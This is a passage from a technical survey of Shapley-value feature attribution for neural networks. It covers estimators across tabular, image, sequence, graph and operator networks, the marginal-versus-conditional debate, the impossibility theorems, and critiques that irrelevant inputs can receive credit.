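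| KernelSHAP | Shapley values of any value function, usually marginal | Negligible in tests; vanishes with more samples | Varies with the coalitions drawn | $B$ runs per coalition, plus a regression | Outputs only |
| Leverage SHAP | Shapley values of any value function, usually marginal | Vanishes with more samples | Varies with the coalitions drawn | $B$ runs per coalition, plus a regression | Outputs only |
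| DeepSHAP | Marginal Shapley values | Yes, unless the network is close to linear between background and input | None for fixed background data | $B$ backward sweeps, whatever the number of players | Layers and activations |
| GradientSHAP | Aumann-Shapley values, averaged over background data | None, but the estimand generally differs from the Shapley values | Varies with the points drawn | One gradient per draw | Gradients |
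| FastSHAP | Usually conditional Shapley values | Yes, from the surrogate and the explainer | Varies between training runs only | One run of the explainer, after costly training | Outputs for many inputs |

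## Applying the method to different network architectures

The Shapley formula is the same for every network, but the user must choose what counts as a player and what replaces an absent one, and both choices depend on the form of the input. Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP need only the network's outputs, so they run on any network. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP as applicable to any differentiable network, although DeepSHAP also needs a rule for each kind of non-linear layer.

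| Network | Players | Treatment of absent players | Usual estimators | Assumption under strain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular | Columns | Values from a baseline or background data | All | Columns can vary independently |
| Convolutional | Pixels or superpixels | Black, grey, blurred or inpainted areas | DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP for pixels, KernelSHAP for superpixels | The network handles altered images sensibly |
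| Vision transformer | Patches | Masked attention or blank patches | KernelSHAP, ViT Shapley | A few patches are enough for a sensible prediction |
| Recurrent | Time steps, features or single cells | Average values | KernelSHAP, adapted as TimeSHAP | An average event carries no information |
| Graph | Nodes or edges | Average features, or removal | Sampling, KernelSHAP, sometimes exact computation | The altered graph still makes sense |
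| Neural operator | Regions of space | Zero or average values | KernelSHAP, OperatorSHAP | The altered input is physically possible |

### Tabular networks

A column of a table may become several inputs to the network. For example, the network may take a loan's purpose as one input per category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. If each of these inputs were a separate player, some coalitions would describe a loan with two purposes or none, so the whole column should be one player.

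Treating columns separately can also produce impossible combinations, such as one person's age with another person's years of employment. Chen, Lundberg and Lee suggest grouping the background data by characteristics people cannot change, such as age and sex, and comparing each person only with a similar group. This could make the combinations more realistic, but it also changes the estimand, as in the earlier example of the 74-year-old man.

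### Convolutional networks

Convolutional networks apply small filters across an image to detect local patterns. The amount of computation DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP need does not depend on the number of players, so each pixel can be a player. For KernelSHAP, the players are usually superpixels, which are connected regions of similar colour.

The simplest way to represent an absent region is to fill it with black or grey, but the edges this creates may not resemble anything in the training images. Blurring avoids hard edges but leaves the region's colour and rough shape, so the player is only partly absent. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the gap based on its surroundings. The result looks more natural, but the generative model may redraw the object that the user wanted to remove, and the attributions also depend on this second model.

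The computation required depends heavily on the number of players. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common input size, has 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which form $2^{196}$ coalitions, or about $10^{59}$. Dividing the same image into 16 superpixels gives only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. In *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022), KernelSHAP needed between 300,000 and 1.2 million network runs to converge on 196 patches, which took from 30 minutes to 2 hours per image. At that speed, running all 65,536 coalitions would take under seven minutes, so exact values for 16 superpixels require less computation than converged KernelSHAP estimates for 196 patches.

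Grouping pixels into superpixels loses detail. A superpixel covers about 3,100 pixels on average and receives a single attribution value, even if one part of it raises the output and another lowers it.

Grouping can also change how much credit a region gets. In the earlier example $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, the output is positive only when all three players are present, so each receives 1/3. If $a$ and $b$ are grouped into a single player, that player and $c$ are both still required, so each receives 1/2. The joint share of $a$ and $b$ falls from 2/3 to 1/2, although the network and the input are the same. Two researchers who segment an image differently can therefore get different Shapley values even if both compute them exactly.

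Another option is to compute the attributions first and then add them up, which would keep the 2/3. Chen, Lundberg and Lee did this for networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage from gene activity. They summed the attributions of individual genes within biological pathways, correcting for genes that belong to several. This requires an estimator that can handle every gene as a player, such as DeepSHAP.

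### Vision transformers and ViT Shapley

A vision transformer turns each patch of an image into a list of numbers, called a token, and combines the tokens through attention, which takes weighted averages. The user can remove a patch by setting its attention scores to a large negative number, which makes its weight practically zero. The patch then needs no replacement pixel values, but a network trained on complete images may still perform poorly when given only a few isolated patches.

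Covert and colleagues removed random patches from images and measured how far the predictions moved from those for the full image. Most ways of removing patches worked well when less than a quarter were missing. When more were missing, the predictions drifted unless the researchers had fine-tuned the network on incomplete images to match the original network's predictions for the complete ones. After fine-tuning, masking attention and setting patches to zero worked about equally well.

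ViT Shapley applies the FastSHAP approach, with the fine-tuned network as the surrogate that handles incomplete inputs, so it estimates conditional values. The explainer is itself a vision transformer, which outputs an attribution for every patch and class in one run. Covert and colleagues proved that its average error is bounded by its training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\phi - \phi\| \le \sqrt{2H_{d-1}\,(\mathcal{L} - \mathcal{L}^*)}$$

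Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the explainer's loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the loss that exact Shapley values would achieve, and $H_{d-1} = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{d-1}$, which is about 5.9 for 196 patches. The bound shows that training moves the explainer towards the exact Shapley values, but it cannot establish how accurate a particular explainer is, because $\mathcal{L}^*$ is unknown.

To measure the actual error, Covert and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence on 100 photographs from ImageNette, a ten-class dataset. ViT Shapley's attributions had a correlation of nearly 0.8 with these reference values for the correct class and nearly 0.7 for the others. KernelSHAP needed about 120,000 runs to become equally accurate, or 40,000 with paired sampling, whereas ViT Shapley took about 10 milliseconds per image. Training the explainer took 0.8 days, roughly the time needed to explain 300 images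 using KernelSHAP with paired sampling, if the hardware was comparable.

A correlation of 0.8 still leaves a noticeable error. When Covert and colleagues removed patches from highest to lowest attribution, the probability of the correct class, averaged over the whole removal, was 0.69 with ViT Shapley, 0.59 with the converged KernelSHAP values, and 0.95 with a random order. ViT Shapley did better than the ten faster or simpler methods they tried, including attention weights and gradients, but the test favours it somewhat because the same fine-tuned network supplied both the coalition values and the scores.

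### Recurrent and time-series networks

A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a summary of earlier steps, the hidden state, from each step to the next. If a user applies KernelSHAP only to the latest step, the hidden state stays fixed and earlier events receive no credit. Treating the hidden state as one extra player gives the earlier events a single combined attribution.

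*TimeSHAP* (Bento, Saleiro and colleagues, 2020) alters the whole sequence, arranged as a grid with a row for each feature and a column for each event. The players can be rows, columns or single cells, and absent ones take average values from the training data. The network therefore processes an average event in place of an absent one. If events normally follow a pattern, such as a login before a transaction, the altered sequence may be unlike any real one.

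Long sequences have too many coalitions to evaluate, so TimeSHAP merges old events into one player. It splits the sequence into an older and a more recent part, treats each as a player, and computes their exact Shapley values from four coalitions. The split starts at the most recent event and moves back until the older part's attribution is below a chosen threshold. In an illustration with 60 events, TimeSHAP merges the first 53, which leaves eight players and 256 coalitions instead of about $10^{18}$.

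The threshold applies only to the net attribution of the older part. If one old event raised the output by 0.3 and another lowered it by 0.3, the two could cancel and disappear from the explanation.

Bento and colleagues tested the method on a network that detects bank account takeovers. In sequences that the network flagged as fraud, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average. Merging old events cut these sequences to a tenth of their length. The client's age also had a notably high attribution. A later audit found more false alarms for older clients, though the attribution alone did not prove that the network was unfair.

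### Graph networks

A graph network takes as input a set of nodes connected by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In each layer, every node combines its own features with those of its neighbours. The players can be nodes or edges. According to *TN-SHAP-G* (2026), defining the game includes choosing whether to replace a node's features or delete the node.

In *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks*, Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) replace the features of absent nodes with the graph's average and leave the edges in place. They avoid deleting nodes because networks trained on whole structures, such as molecules, perform poorly on isolated fragments. But with the edges in place, absent nodes still pass messages to their neighbours, so the attributions reveal little about the importance of the connections.

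The natural way to leave an edge out of a coalition is to delete it from the graph. *Explainable Fraud Detection with GNNExplainer and Shapley Values* (2025) estimates an edge's attribution by sampling coalitions with and without it, and interprets a highly negative value as a sign that deleting the edge would change the predicted class. This does not follow, because the attribution averages the edge's effect over many partial graphs, and deleting the edge from the full graph is only one of those cases.

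Most methods for graphs rely on sampling, including *GraphSVX* (2021) and *Shapley-Value-Based Graph Sparsification for GNN Inference* (2025), but some graph networks allow exact computation. After $\ell$ layers, a node's final representation depends only on the set $N_i$ of nodes within $\ell$ steps of it. If the network adds or averages these representations and applies a linear output layer, the value function splits into small games:

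$$v(S) = \sum_i v_i(S \cap N_i)$$

Because Shapley values are linear, those of the small games add up to those of the full game. For a molecule with 30 atoms, Muschalik and colleagues needed 7,693 network runs instead of more than a billion. The shortcut fails if the output layers are non-linear, because distant nodes can then interact.

### Neural operators and OperatorSHAP

Neural operators are networks that map one function to another. For example, one might map the temperature along a rod now to the temperature a minute later. The same trained network accepts measurements at 128 points or at 1,024. This is a problem for Shapley attributions because a finer grid has more players, and an explainer like FastSHAP's works only for a fixed set of players.

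Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) introduced OperatorSHAP, which explains the network's output at one chosen point. The players are regions of the input's domain, and absent regions usually take the value zero. The explainer outputs a density over the domain, and a region's attribution is the integral of that density over the region, whatever grid is used.

Under smoothness conditions, the Shapley values approach the theoretical target, the Aumann-Shapley value, as the grid becomes finer. On a fine grid, each region has little effect alone, and including a random half of the regions affects the output much as moving the whole input halfway from the baseline would.

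The explainer has nearly the same architecture as the network it explains, plus an extra input that marks the chosen point. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw an input function, a point to explain and a set of coalitions with their complements. The coalitions follow KernelSHAP's distribution.
2. Run the original network with the absent regions set to the baseline.
3. Integrate the explainer's density over each coalition, after a correction that makes the total satisfy additivity.
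4. Adjust the explainer to reduce the squared difference between these integrals and the coalition values.

The training data contain grids of several sizes, so one explainer can serve them all.

Stiller and colleagues tested OperatorSHAP on ten simulated physical systems and two sets of airflow and fluid-flow data. The reference values came from a sampling estimator that used 300,000 network runs per explanation, or 50,000 for the airfoil. KernelSHAP used 1,024 runs, or 2,048 for the finest grids. The table gives median results for four systems. Relative error is the size of the difference from the reference divided by the size of the reference.

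| System | Players | OperatorSHAP: correlation | OperatorSHAP: relative error | KernelSHAP: correlation | Integrated Gradients: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers' equation (simplified fluid flow) | 64 | 0.995 | 0.10 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| | 256 | 0.985 | 0.20 | 0.946 | 0.997 |
| | 1,024 | 0.900 | 0.48 | 0.050 | 0.958 |
| Shallow water | 64 | 0.996 | 0.09 | 0.970 | 0.729 |
| | 256 | 0.964 | 0.31 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
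| | 1,024 | 0.923 | 0.53 | 0.136 | 0.898 |
| Flow past a cylinder | 64 | 0.946 | 0.32 | 0.991 | 0.916 |
| Flow past an airfoil | 64 | 0.737 | 0.66 | 0.977 | 0.727 |

OperatorSHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP is clearest on fine grids, where KernelSHAP had far too few samples. Errors can still be large when correlations are high. With 1,024 players, the relative error was about one half for both systems. Some of this error probably comes from the reference. Integrated Gradients should be almost exact for a network that has learned the heat equation well, because the equation is linear, yet it also differed from the reference by 39% on the finest two-dimensional grid.

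Integrated Gradients matched or beat OperatorSHAP on many of the systems. But when Stiller and colleagues replaced the output with a yes-or-no decision, the gradient was zero almost everywhere, so all of the Integrated Gradients attributions were zero. OperatorSHAP still had correlations of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.83 on the three grids for Burgers' equation.

Stiller and colleagues also compared OperatorSHAP with exact formulas. For heat flow, the explainer's density matched the known solution. For a pattern moving at constant speed, the explainer correctly highlighted where the pattern had come from, but put an even larger spike at the point being explained. The researchers traced the spike to connections in the network that pass the local input straight to the output, so the attribution had revealed a flaw in the network.

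The choice of baseline greatly affected the attributions for a network that models fluid seeping through porous material. A baseline of zero makes a region impermeable and blocks the flow. When Stiller and colleagues used the average permeability instead, the new reference attributions had a median correlation of −0.24 with the old ones.

Training OperatorSHAP saves computation overall only after 11,000 to 370,000 explanations, depending on the system and the method it replaces. It therefore suits a network that stays unchanged for a long time and needs an explanation for every prediction.

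### Passing attributions through a series of models

A bank's loan model may use a credit score that another company's model calculated. Applicants cannot learn from the score's attribution which facts about them mattered, and KernelSHAP could identify those facts only with access to both models.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee solve this by extending DeepLIFT's Rescale rule from layers to whole models. Let $u$ be the credit score, $\phi_u$ its attribution in the bank's model, and $\phi_j^{(1)}$ the attribution of fact $j$ in the credit-score model. For an applicant $x$ and a baseline applicant $x^b$, the attribution of fact $j$ through the score is

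$$\phi_j = \phi_j^{(1)} \times \frac{\phi_u}{u(x) - u(x^b)}$$

Suppose one company's model gives an applicant a score 40 points above the baseline applicant's, with 30 points due to payment history and 10 to low debts. If a bank's model attributes 0.08 of its output to the score, each point corresponds to 0.002, so payment history receives 0.06 and low debts 0.02. The final attribution is the average over many baseline applicants, as in DeepSHAP. Each model can use its own method, such as DeepLIFT for a neural network or an exact algorithm for decision trees. The companies have to share attributions and scores for the same baseline applicants, but they can keep their models secret.

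The rule preserves additivity but shares DeepLIFT's bias. It also sets the ratio to zero when the two scores are equal. If payment history added 30 points and high debts removed 30, both would receive zero attribution through the score, even if the bank's model were linear and the exact values were 0.06 and −0.06. Averaging over many baseline applicants reduces this problem, because few will have exactly the same score as the applicant being explained.

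The last step in the series can also be a function that measures the model's error. Chen, Lundberg and Lee tried this with a tree model that predicts deaths from health survey data, after changing body weight from kilograms to pounds in two rounds of the survey. The ordinary attributions for those rounds still followed the usual pattern, which made the mistake hard to spot. Attributions of the model's error exposed the mistake among people who had died, because the inflated body weights made the model wrongly predict survival. The mistake remained hidden among survivors, because the same change made the model's correct predictions more confident.

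## What mathematical results show

The four axioms give a unique answer only once someone has chosen a value function. Within the resulting game, each axiom rules out other methods. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) presents the Shapley value as the overlap of two larger families of methods. Without symmetry, a method could favour certain orders of arrival, for instance by always adding $a$ first. Without additivity, it could weight the coalitions differently. In the earlier example $\text{ReLU}(a + b + c - 2)$, weighting all coalitions equally would give each input 1/4 instead of 1/3, for a total of 3/4 instead of 1.

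### The choice of baseline

For the network $f(a,b) = \text{ReLU}(2a + b - 1)$ and the input (1, 1), the baseline (0, 0) gives Shapley attributions of 1.5 to $a$ and 0.5 to $b$. With the baseline (0, 1), $b$ already has its final value and receives 0, while $a$ receives 2 because changing it raises the output from 0 to 2. Someone who sees no reason to prefer either baseline could average the two results, which gives 1.75 and 0.25. The network outputs 0 at both baselines, so the attributions sum to 2 in all three cases, and a reader cannot tell from the sum which baseline was used.

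Sundararajan and Najmi consider the freedom to choose a baseline useful. For example, a bank explaining why it refused someone a loan can choose a baseline applicant of the same age, so that age receives no credit and the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They concede that choosing a baseline takes thought and that sometimes no choice is compelling. In that case, they suggest averaging over baselines drawn from a distribution, although the result then also varies with the sample drawn.

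Researchers have also tried to state axioms about the network itself instead of the value function. When inputs can take any numerical value, infinitely many methods satisfy the usual four axioms, so proving uniqueness requires more axioms. One is that attributions must not depend on units of measurement, so a temperature gets the same attribution in Celsius as in Fahrenheit. Another is monotonicity: if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input must not lower its attribution. Shapley values with a single baseline are the only method that satisfies all six axioms.

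Replacing monotonicity with proportionality singles out Integrated Gradients instead. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the inputs' values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at (5, 1), where the output is 216, Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Each method is the only one that satisfies its own reasonable list of requirements, so uniqueness alone is a weak argument for either.

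DeepSHAP can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function, because it applies the Shapley formula to one layer at a time. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with the product $abc$, where the input is all ones and the baseline all zeros. The exact attributions are 1/3 each. If a network first multiplies $a$ by $b$ and then multiplies the result by $c$, a layer-by-layer calculation attributes 1/2 to $c$ and 1/4 each to $a$ and $b$. If the network multiplies $b$ by $c$ first, $a$ gets 1/2, and $b$ and $c$ get 1/4 each.

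### Marginal and conditional values

When a user averages over data, there is a further choice. Let $x_S$ be the values of the present inputs and $X_{\bar S}$ random values for the absent ones. The two main value functions are

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

The marginal version of Shapley values draws the absent inputs from the data without regard to the present ones, while the conditional version draws them only from cases that match the present ones. Many papers call these versions "interventional" and "observational", respectively. Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree for every model only if the inputs are independent of one another.

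*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of the difference. The model is $f(a, b) = a$, so it ignores $b$. In the data, $b$ always equals $a$, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input to explain is (1, 1).

| Coalition | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ alone | 1 | 1 |
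| $b$ alone | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two calculations differ only when $b$ alone is known. If $b$ is 1, $a$ must also be 1, so the conditional expectation rises to 1. The marginal calculation does not use this dependence and leaves $a$ at its average. This gives marginal attributions of 0.5 for $a$ and 0 for $b$, and conditional attributions of 0.25 each.

Janzing and colleagues explain that the conditional result satisfies the null player axiom for the value function, in which $b$ makes a difference. The result violates the axiom for the model itself, which never uses $b$ and is what most readers care about.

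#### The case for marginal values

Janzing and colleagues use the theory of causation, which distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Observing $b = 1$ changes what we should expect of $a$, but setting $b$ to 1 does not. They argue that we should set an input to find out what it does inside a program, and the expected output after setting the inputs in $S$ equals the marginal value. This requires no knowledge of causes in the outside world, because the numbers fed into a program cause its output.

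The same argument limits what marginal Shapley values can show about the world. *Null importance* (2026) calls a variable causally null if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of the real outcome unchanged. For example, a bank's network may respond strongly to an input that has no effect on whether people repay.

Sundararajan and Najmi add practical objections to conditional values. An auditor might want to confirm that a network ignores a protected characteristic such as sex. Conditional values could still attribute part of the output to sex, because it correlates with inputs the network does use. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression, and it used three of its ten inputs. The conditional method gave non-zero attributions to the other seven as well.

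A feature's conditional attribution can also fall when raising that feature raises the output. In another of their examples, the model is $f = 100a + b$ and the data consist of three equally likely cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The conditional attribution of $b$ is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1), although the output rises from 100 to 101. This happens because $b = 0$ occurs only with $a = 1$, so it is evidence of a high output.

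#### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from what a person would expect the output to be if they knew only some of the inputs. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest average squared error given those inputs. In the example above, someone who knows only that $b$ is 1 can be certain that the output is 1, but the marginal value of 0.5 does not reflect this.

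Some researchers point out that inputs are very rarely independent in practice, and warn that treating them as independent can give very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But these explanations are wrong only if the goal is to compute conditional values. Janzing and colleagues regard marginal values as correct and object to attempts to "improve" SHAP by making it more conditional. An accuracy test cannot settle this disagreement, because the two groups would measure accuracy against different exact values.

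The stronger argument against marginal values is that they depend on a network's outputs for unrealistic inputs. To find the marginal value of $b$ alone, we must run the model on (0, 1), a combination that never occurs. Training on real data doesn't determine the output there. The four models below all output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), so no test on real data could distinguish them.

| Model | Output at (0, 1) | Output at (1, 0) | Marginal attributions at (1, 1) | Conditional attributions at (1, 1) |
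|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $b$ | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $(a+b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| $11a - 10b$ | −10 | 11 | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Both of the last model's marginal attributions are at least ten times the size of any in the other rows, only because of how the model behaves on impossible inputs. This could be useful to an engineer, since the model will fail badly if one of the two sensors behind $a$ and $b$ breaks, but it is a distraction for someone who wants to know which measurements carry information about the outcome.

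Sundararajan and Najmi consider Integrated Gradients less unrealistic for images with a black baseline, because it only darkens the whole picture instead of mixing black and original pixels.

Conditional Shapley values avoid impossible inputs but are hard to estimate. The required distribution is typically unknown, as *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) points out. The most direct method averages the model's output over the training examples that match the inputs in the coalition. If a patient shares no exact measurement with any other patient, the patient is the only match for every non-empty coalition. The first input added then gets all the credit, and averaging over all orderings gives every input an equal share. Sundararajan and Najmi found that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data made all ten attributions identical. Counting near matches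 reduces the problem, but the attributions then depend on how near a match has to be.

#### Matching the value function to the question

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that marginal and conditional Shapley values suit different purposes. When the aim was to change a model's prediction, marginal values identified more effective changes. When the aim was to find which genes influence a biological outcome, conditional values recovered more of the true genes from a sparse linear model. Such a model tends to use only one gene from a correlated group, and conditional values spread the credit back over the group. Marginal values recovered more of the true genes when the training method already spread weight over correlated inputs. Either the training method or the attribution method can therefore account for the correlation.

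Marginal Shapley values are better for checking whether a network uses an input, as long as the user remembers that they partly reflect the network's behaviour on unrealistic data. Conditional Shapley values suit questions about the information inputs carry. Which kind is easier for people to use is a separate, empirical question.

Even the word "marginal" can refer to more than one procedure. The definition above draws all the absent inputs from the same background case, which preserves the connections among them. Some methods draw each absent input separately. For the product $ab$ with the duplicated inputs of the earlier example, the average output is 0.5 under the first procedure and 0.25 under the second, so each input's attribution at (1, 1) is 0.25 under the first and 0.375 under the second.

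### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what attributions reveal about a network's behaviour near the input once a user has chosen a value function and computed it exactly. The tasks it considers include recourse, where the user wants to know whether to raise or lower an input to increase the output, and detecting spurious inputs. For example, a hospital may want to know whether a network that reads X-rays responds to small changes in a watermark.

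The main theorem has four conditions:

- The attributions satisfy additivity.
- If a network is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input receives the attribution that its own function would receive alone.
- The background data include values of the input outside the neighbourhood that interests the user.
- The network could belong to a rich class of functions, which can combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

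The user has two hypotheses about the network's behaviour near the input, such as "rising" and "falling", and decides between them by looking at the attributions. Sensitivity is the worst-case probability of detecting the second behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case probability of correctly accepting the first. The theorem states that for any decision rule

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

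A user who tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which reaches this limit, so no way of reading the attributions can do better than a coin toss in the worst case.

#### Why the theorem holds

When a network has a single input $x$, additivity requires the attribution to $x$ to equal the network's output minus its output at the baseline. The following three small networks are evaluated at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0.

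| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Attribution | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| $2\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| $3\,\text{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |

The attribution depends on the network's outputs at the baseline, 0, and the input, 1, while the user's question is about the slope at 1. A network can have any slope at 1 and still produce any attribution if its output changes by the right amount between the baseline and the neighbourhood of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove the general result that, for every local behaviour and every target attribution, some network has both.

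The problem remains when the network has other inputs, because the network might ignore all of them. Under the second condition, $x$ must then have the same attribution as in the single-input case.

An input can also have an attribution of zero even though changing it would change the output. The network $-\text{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - 0.5)$ outputs 0 at both 0 and 1, so $x$ has an attribution of zero, yet the output rises if $x$ increases from 1. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for taking Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trials' results for patient survival.

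#### Asking the network directly

The three networks in the table output 1.1, 1 and 0.9 at $x = 1.1$, so running them at that point distinguishes them. For very small changes in the input, the gradient gives the same information. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can be used to determine perfectly whether the output is sensitive to the input within a small enough neighbourhood.

For larger neighbourhoods, one proposal is to run the network at random points and check whether the output changes. This works if the function's steepness is limited. Any change in the output then spans some minimum width, so each random point has at least a fixed probability $p$ of landing in it. The probability that all $n$ points miss the change is at most $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

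The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of inputs that can change together. By one calculation, about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output for a watermark of ten pixels, with over 90% probability and no false alarms. This assumes that the pixels vary by 5% and that the slope is at most 1. It is a worst-case figure for a method that uses no other information about the network.

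#### Experiments with trained networks

The theorem covers every network in a rich class, but attribution methods might work better on trained networks than on the worst cases in that class. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the methods to explain each network's outputs on twenty examples, and found the correct answers by varying one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

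The recourse results depend partly on how the experimenters read the attributions. They predicted that raising an input would help if its attribution exceeded some threshold. In a linear model, the marginal attribution of input $j$ is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$$

where $\beta_j$ is its coefficient. If income has a positive coefficient, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative attribution for it, although earning more would raise the score. The threshold rule fails here, while dividing by the distance from the average would recover the coefficient exactly. The experiments are good evidence against a common way of reading SHAP values, but they did not test the best possible one. The theorem does cover every way of reading them, although only in the worst case.

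#### What the theorems leave open

The theorem concerns what a user can infer from attribution methods that satisfy its requirements, as Shapley values with a baseline do. Sarpong and Commey misread it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

The theorem doesn't affect statements that compare the input with the baseline. In the table above, for example, moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raised the output by 1 in all three networks. The theorem also applies only when the user sees attributions for a single input. A user who saw them at both 1 and 1.1 could tell the three networks apart, because the attributions would differ by exactly the change in output.

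Users can avoid the theorem's limits if they know more about the network. For example, if it is linear, the formula above gives the slope. Ordinary smoothness is not enough, because the counterexamples need only gentle curves. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for the very simple family $f(x) = cx^n - x$ with $c$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the attribution differs from that of the slope for between 25% and 50% of the functions, under their choice of input and background data.

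Conditional values fall outside the theorem when inputs are correlated. For the model $f = a$ with the duplicate input $b$, they violate the second condition because $b$ receives 0.25 although its own function is zero. Falling outside the theorem gives conditional values no advantage in practice. When inputs are independent, conditional values equal marginal values, so the theorem applies to them.

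### Irrelevant inputs that receive credit

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, criticise the value function for a different reason. Their example has two independent inputs, so marginal and conditional values coincide, and the model uses both inputs. The outputs are:

| $a$ | $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

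A network with a single ReLU unit, $-0.5 + 1.5a + 2b - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, produces exactly these outputs. The input to explain is $(a, b) = (1, 1)$, and an absent feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

The value is 0.75, the average of all four outputs, when neither input is present. It is 1 with $a$ alone, 1.25 with $b$ alone, and 1 with both. Adding $a$ first raises the value by 0.25 and adding it second lowers the value by 0.25, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0. Adding $b$ first raises the value by 0.5 and adding it second changes nothing, so its Shapley value is 0.25.

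When $a = 1$, the output is 1 whatever the value of $b$, so it cannot change unless $a$ changes. The attributions nevertheless assign all the credit to $b$ and none to $a$.

#### The definition of relevance

Marques-Silva and colleagues base their criticism on sufficient sets. A set of inputs is sufficient if fixing them at their actual values guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any input would make it insufficient. An input is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. In the example, the only minimal sufficient set contains $a$ alone, so $b$ is irrelevant. For networks with continuous outputs, the user has to decide how small a change in the output to ignore.

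The example belongs to a large family. If the first two outputs are $1 - 6\alpha$ and $1 + 2\alpha$, the Shapley values are 0 for $a$ and $\alpha$ for $b$, so the irrelevant input $b$ can receive any amount of credit. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, found the first such cases by searching through small logical functions. Later that year, they proved in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that such functions exist for any number of inputs above two or three. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, also describe continuous models with the same problem.

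Even with a single baseline, the irrelevant input $b$ can still get more credit than $a$. In the example, the baseline (0, 0) gives Shapley values of 0.5 for $a$ and 1 for $b$.

#### Does the example answer a different question?

A defender of Shapley values can reply that they are meant to divide the difference between this output and the average output among the inputs, not to measure relevance. Without knowing any inputs, one would expect an output of 0.75. Learning that $b$ is 1 raises that expectation to 1.25, so $b$ does contribute in this sense. The value for $a$ is zero because it averages a gain and an equal loss. The null player axiom requires a value of zero for an input that never adds anything, but it allows other inputs to have that value too.

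Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that older criticisms of attribution methods met a similar objection, that the methods aim to rank inputs and not to select a sufficient set. They reply that a ranking should still not put irrelevant inputs above relevant ones, because people will use it to decide what to examine. They add in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that nobody has proved that Shapley values capture any particular property of a good explanation.

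The objection is a valid defence of the calculation, but the scores can still mislead the people who use them. A bank employee who sees "0" next to an applicant's income will probably conclude that income did not matter, and the example shows that this conclusion can be completely wrong. The example and the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues each refute a way of interpreting the scores, but neither shows how often trained networks produce such cases.

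#### The proposed repair

Marques-Silva and colleagues keep the Shapley formula and replace the value function:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient for the output} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

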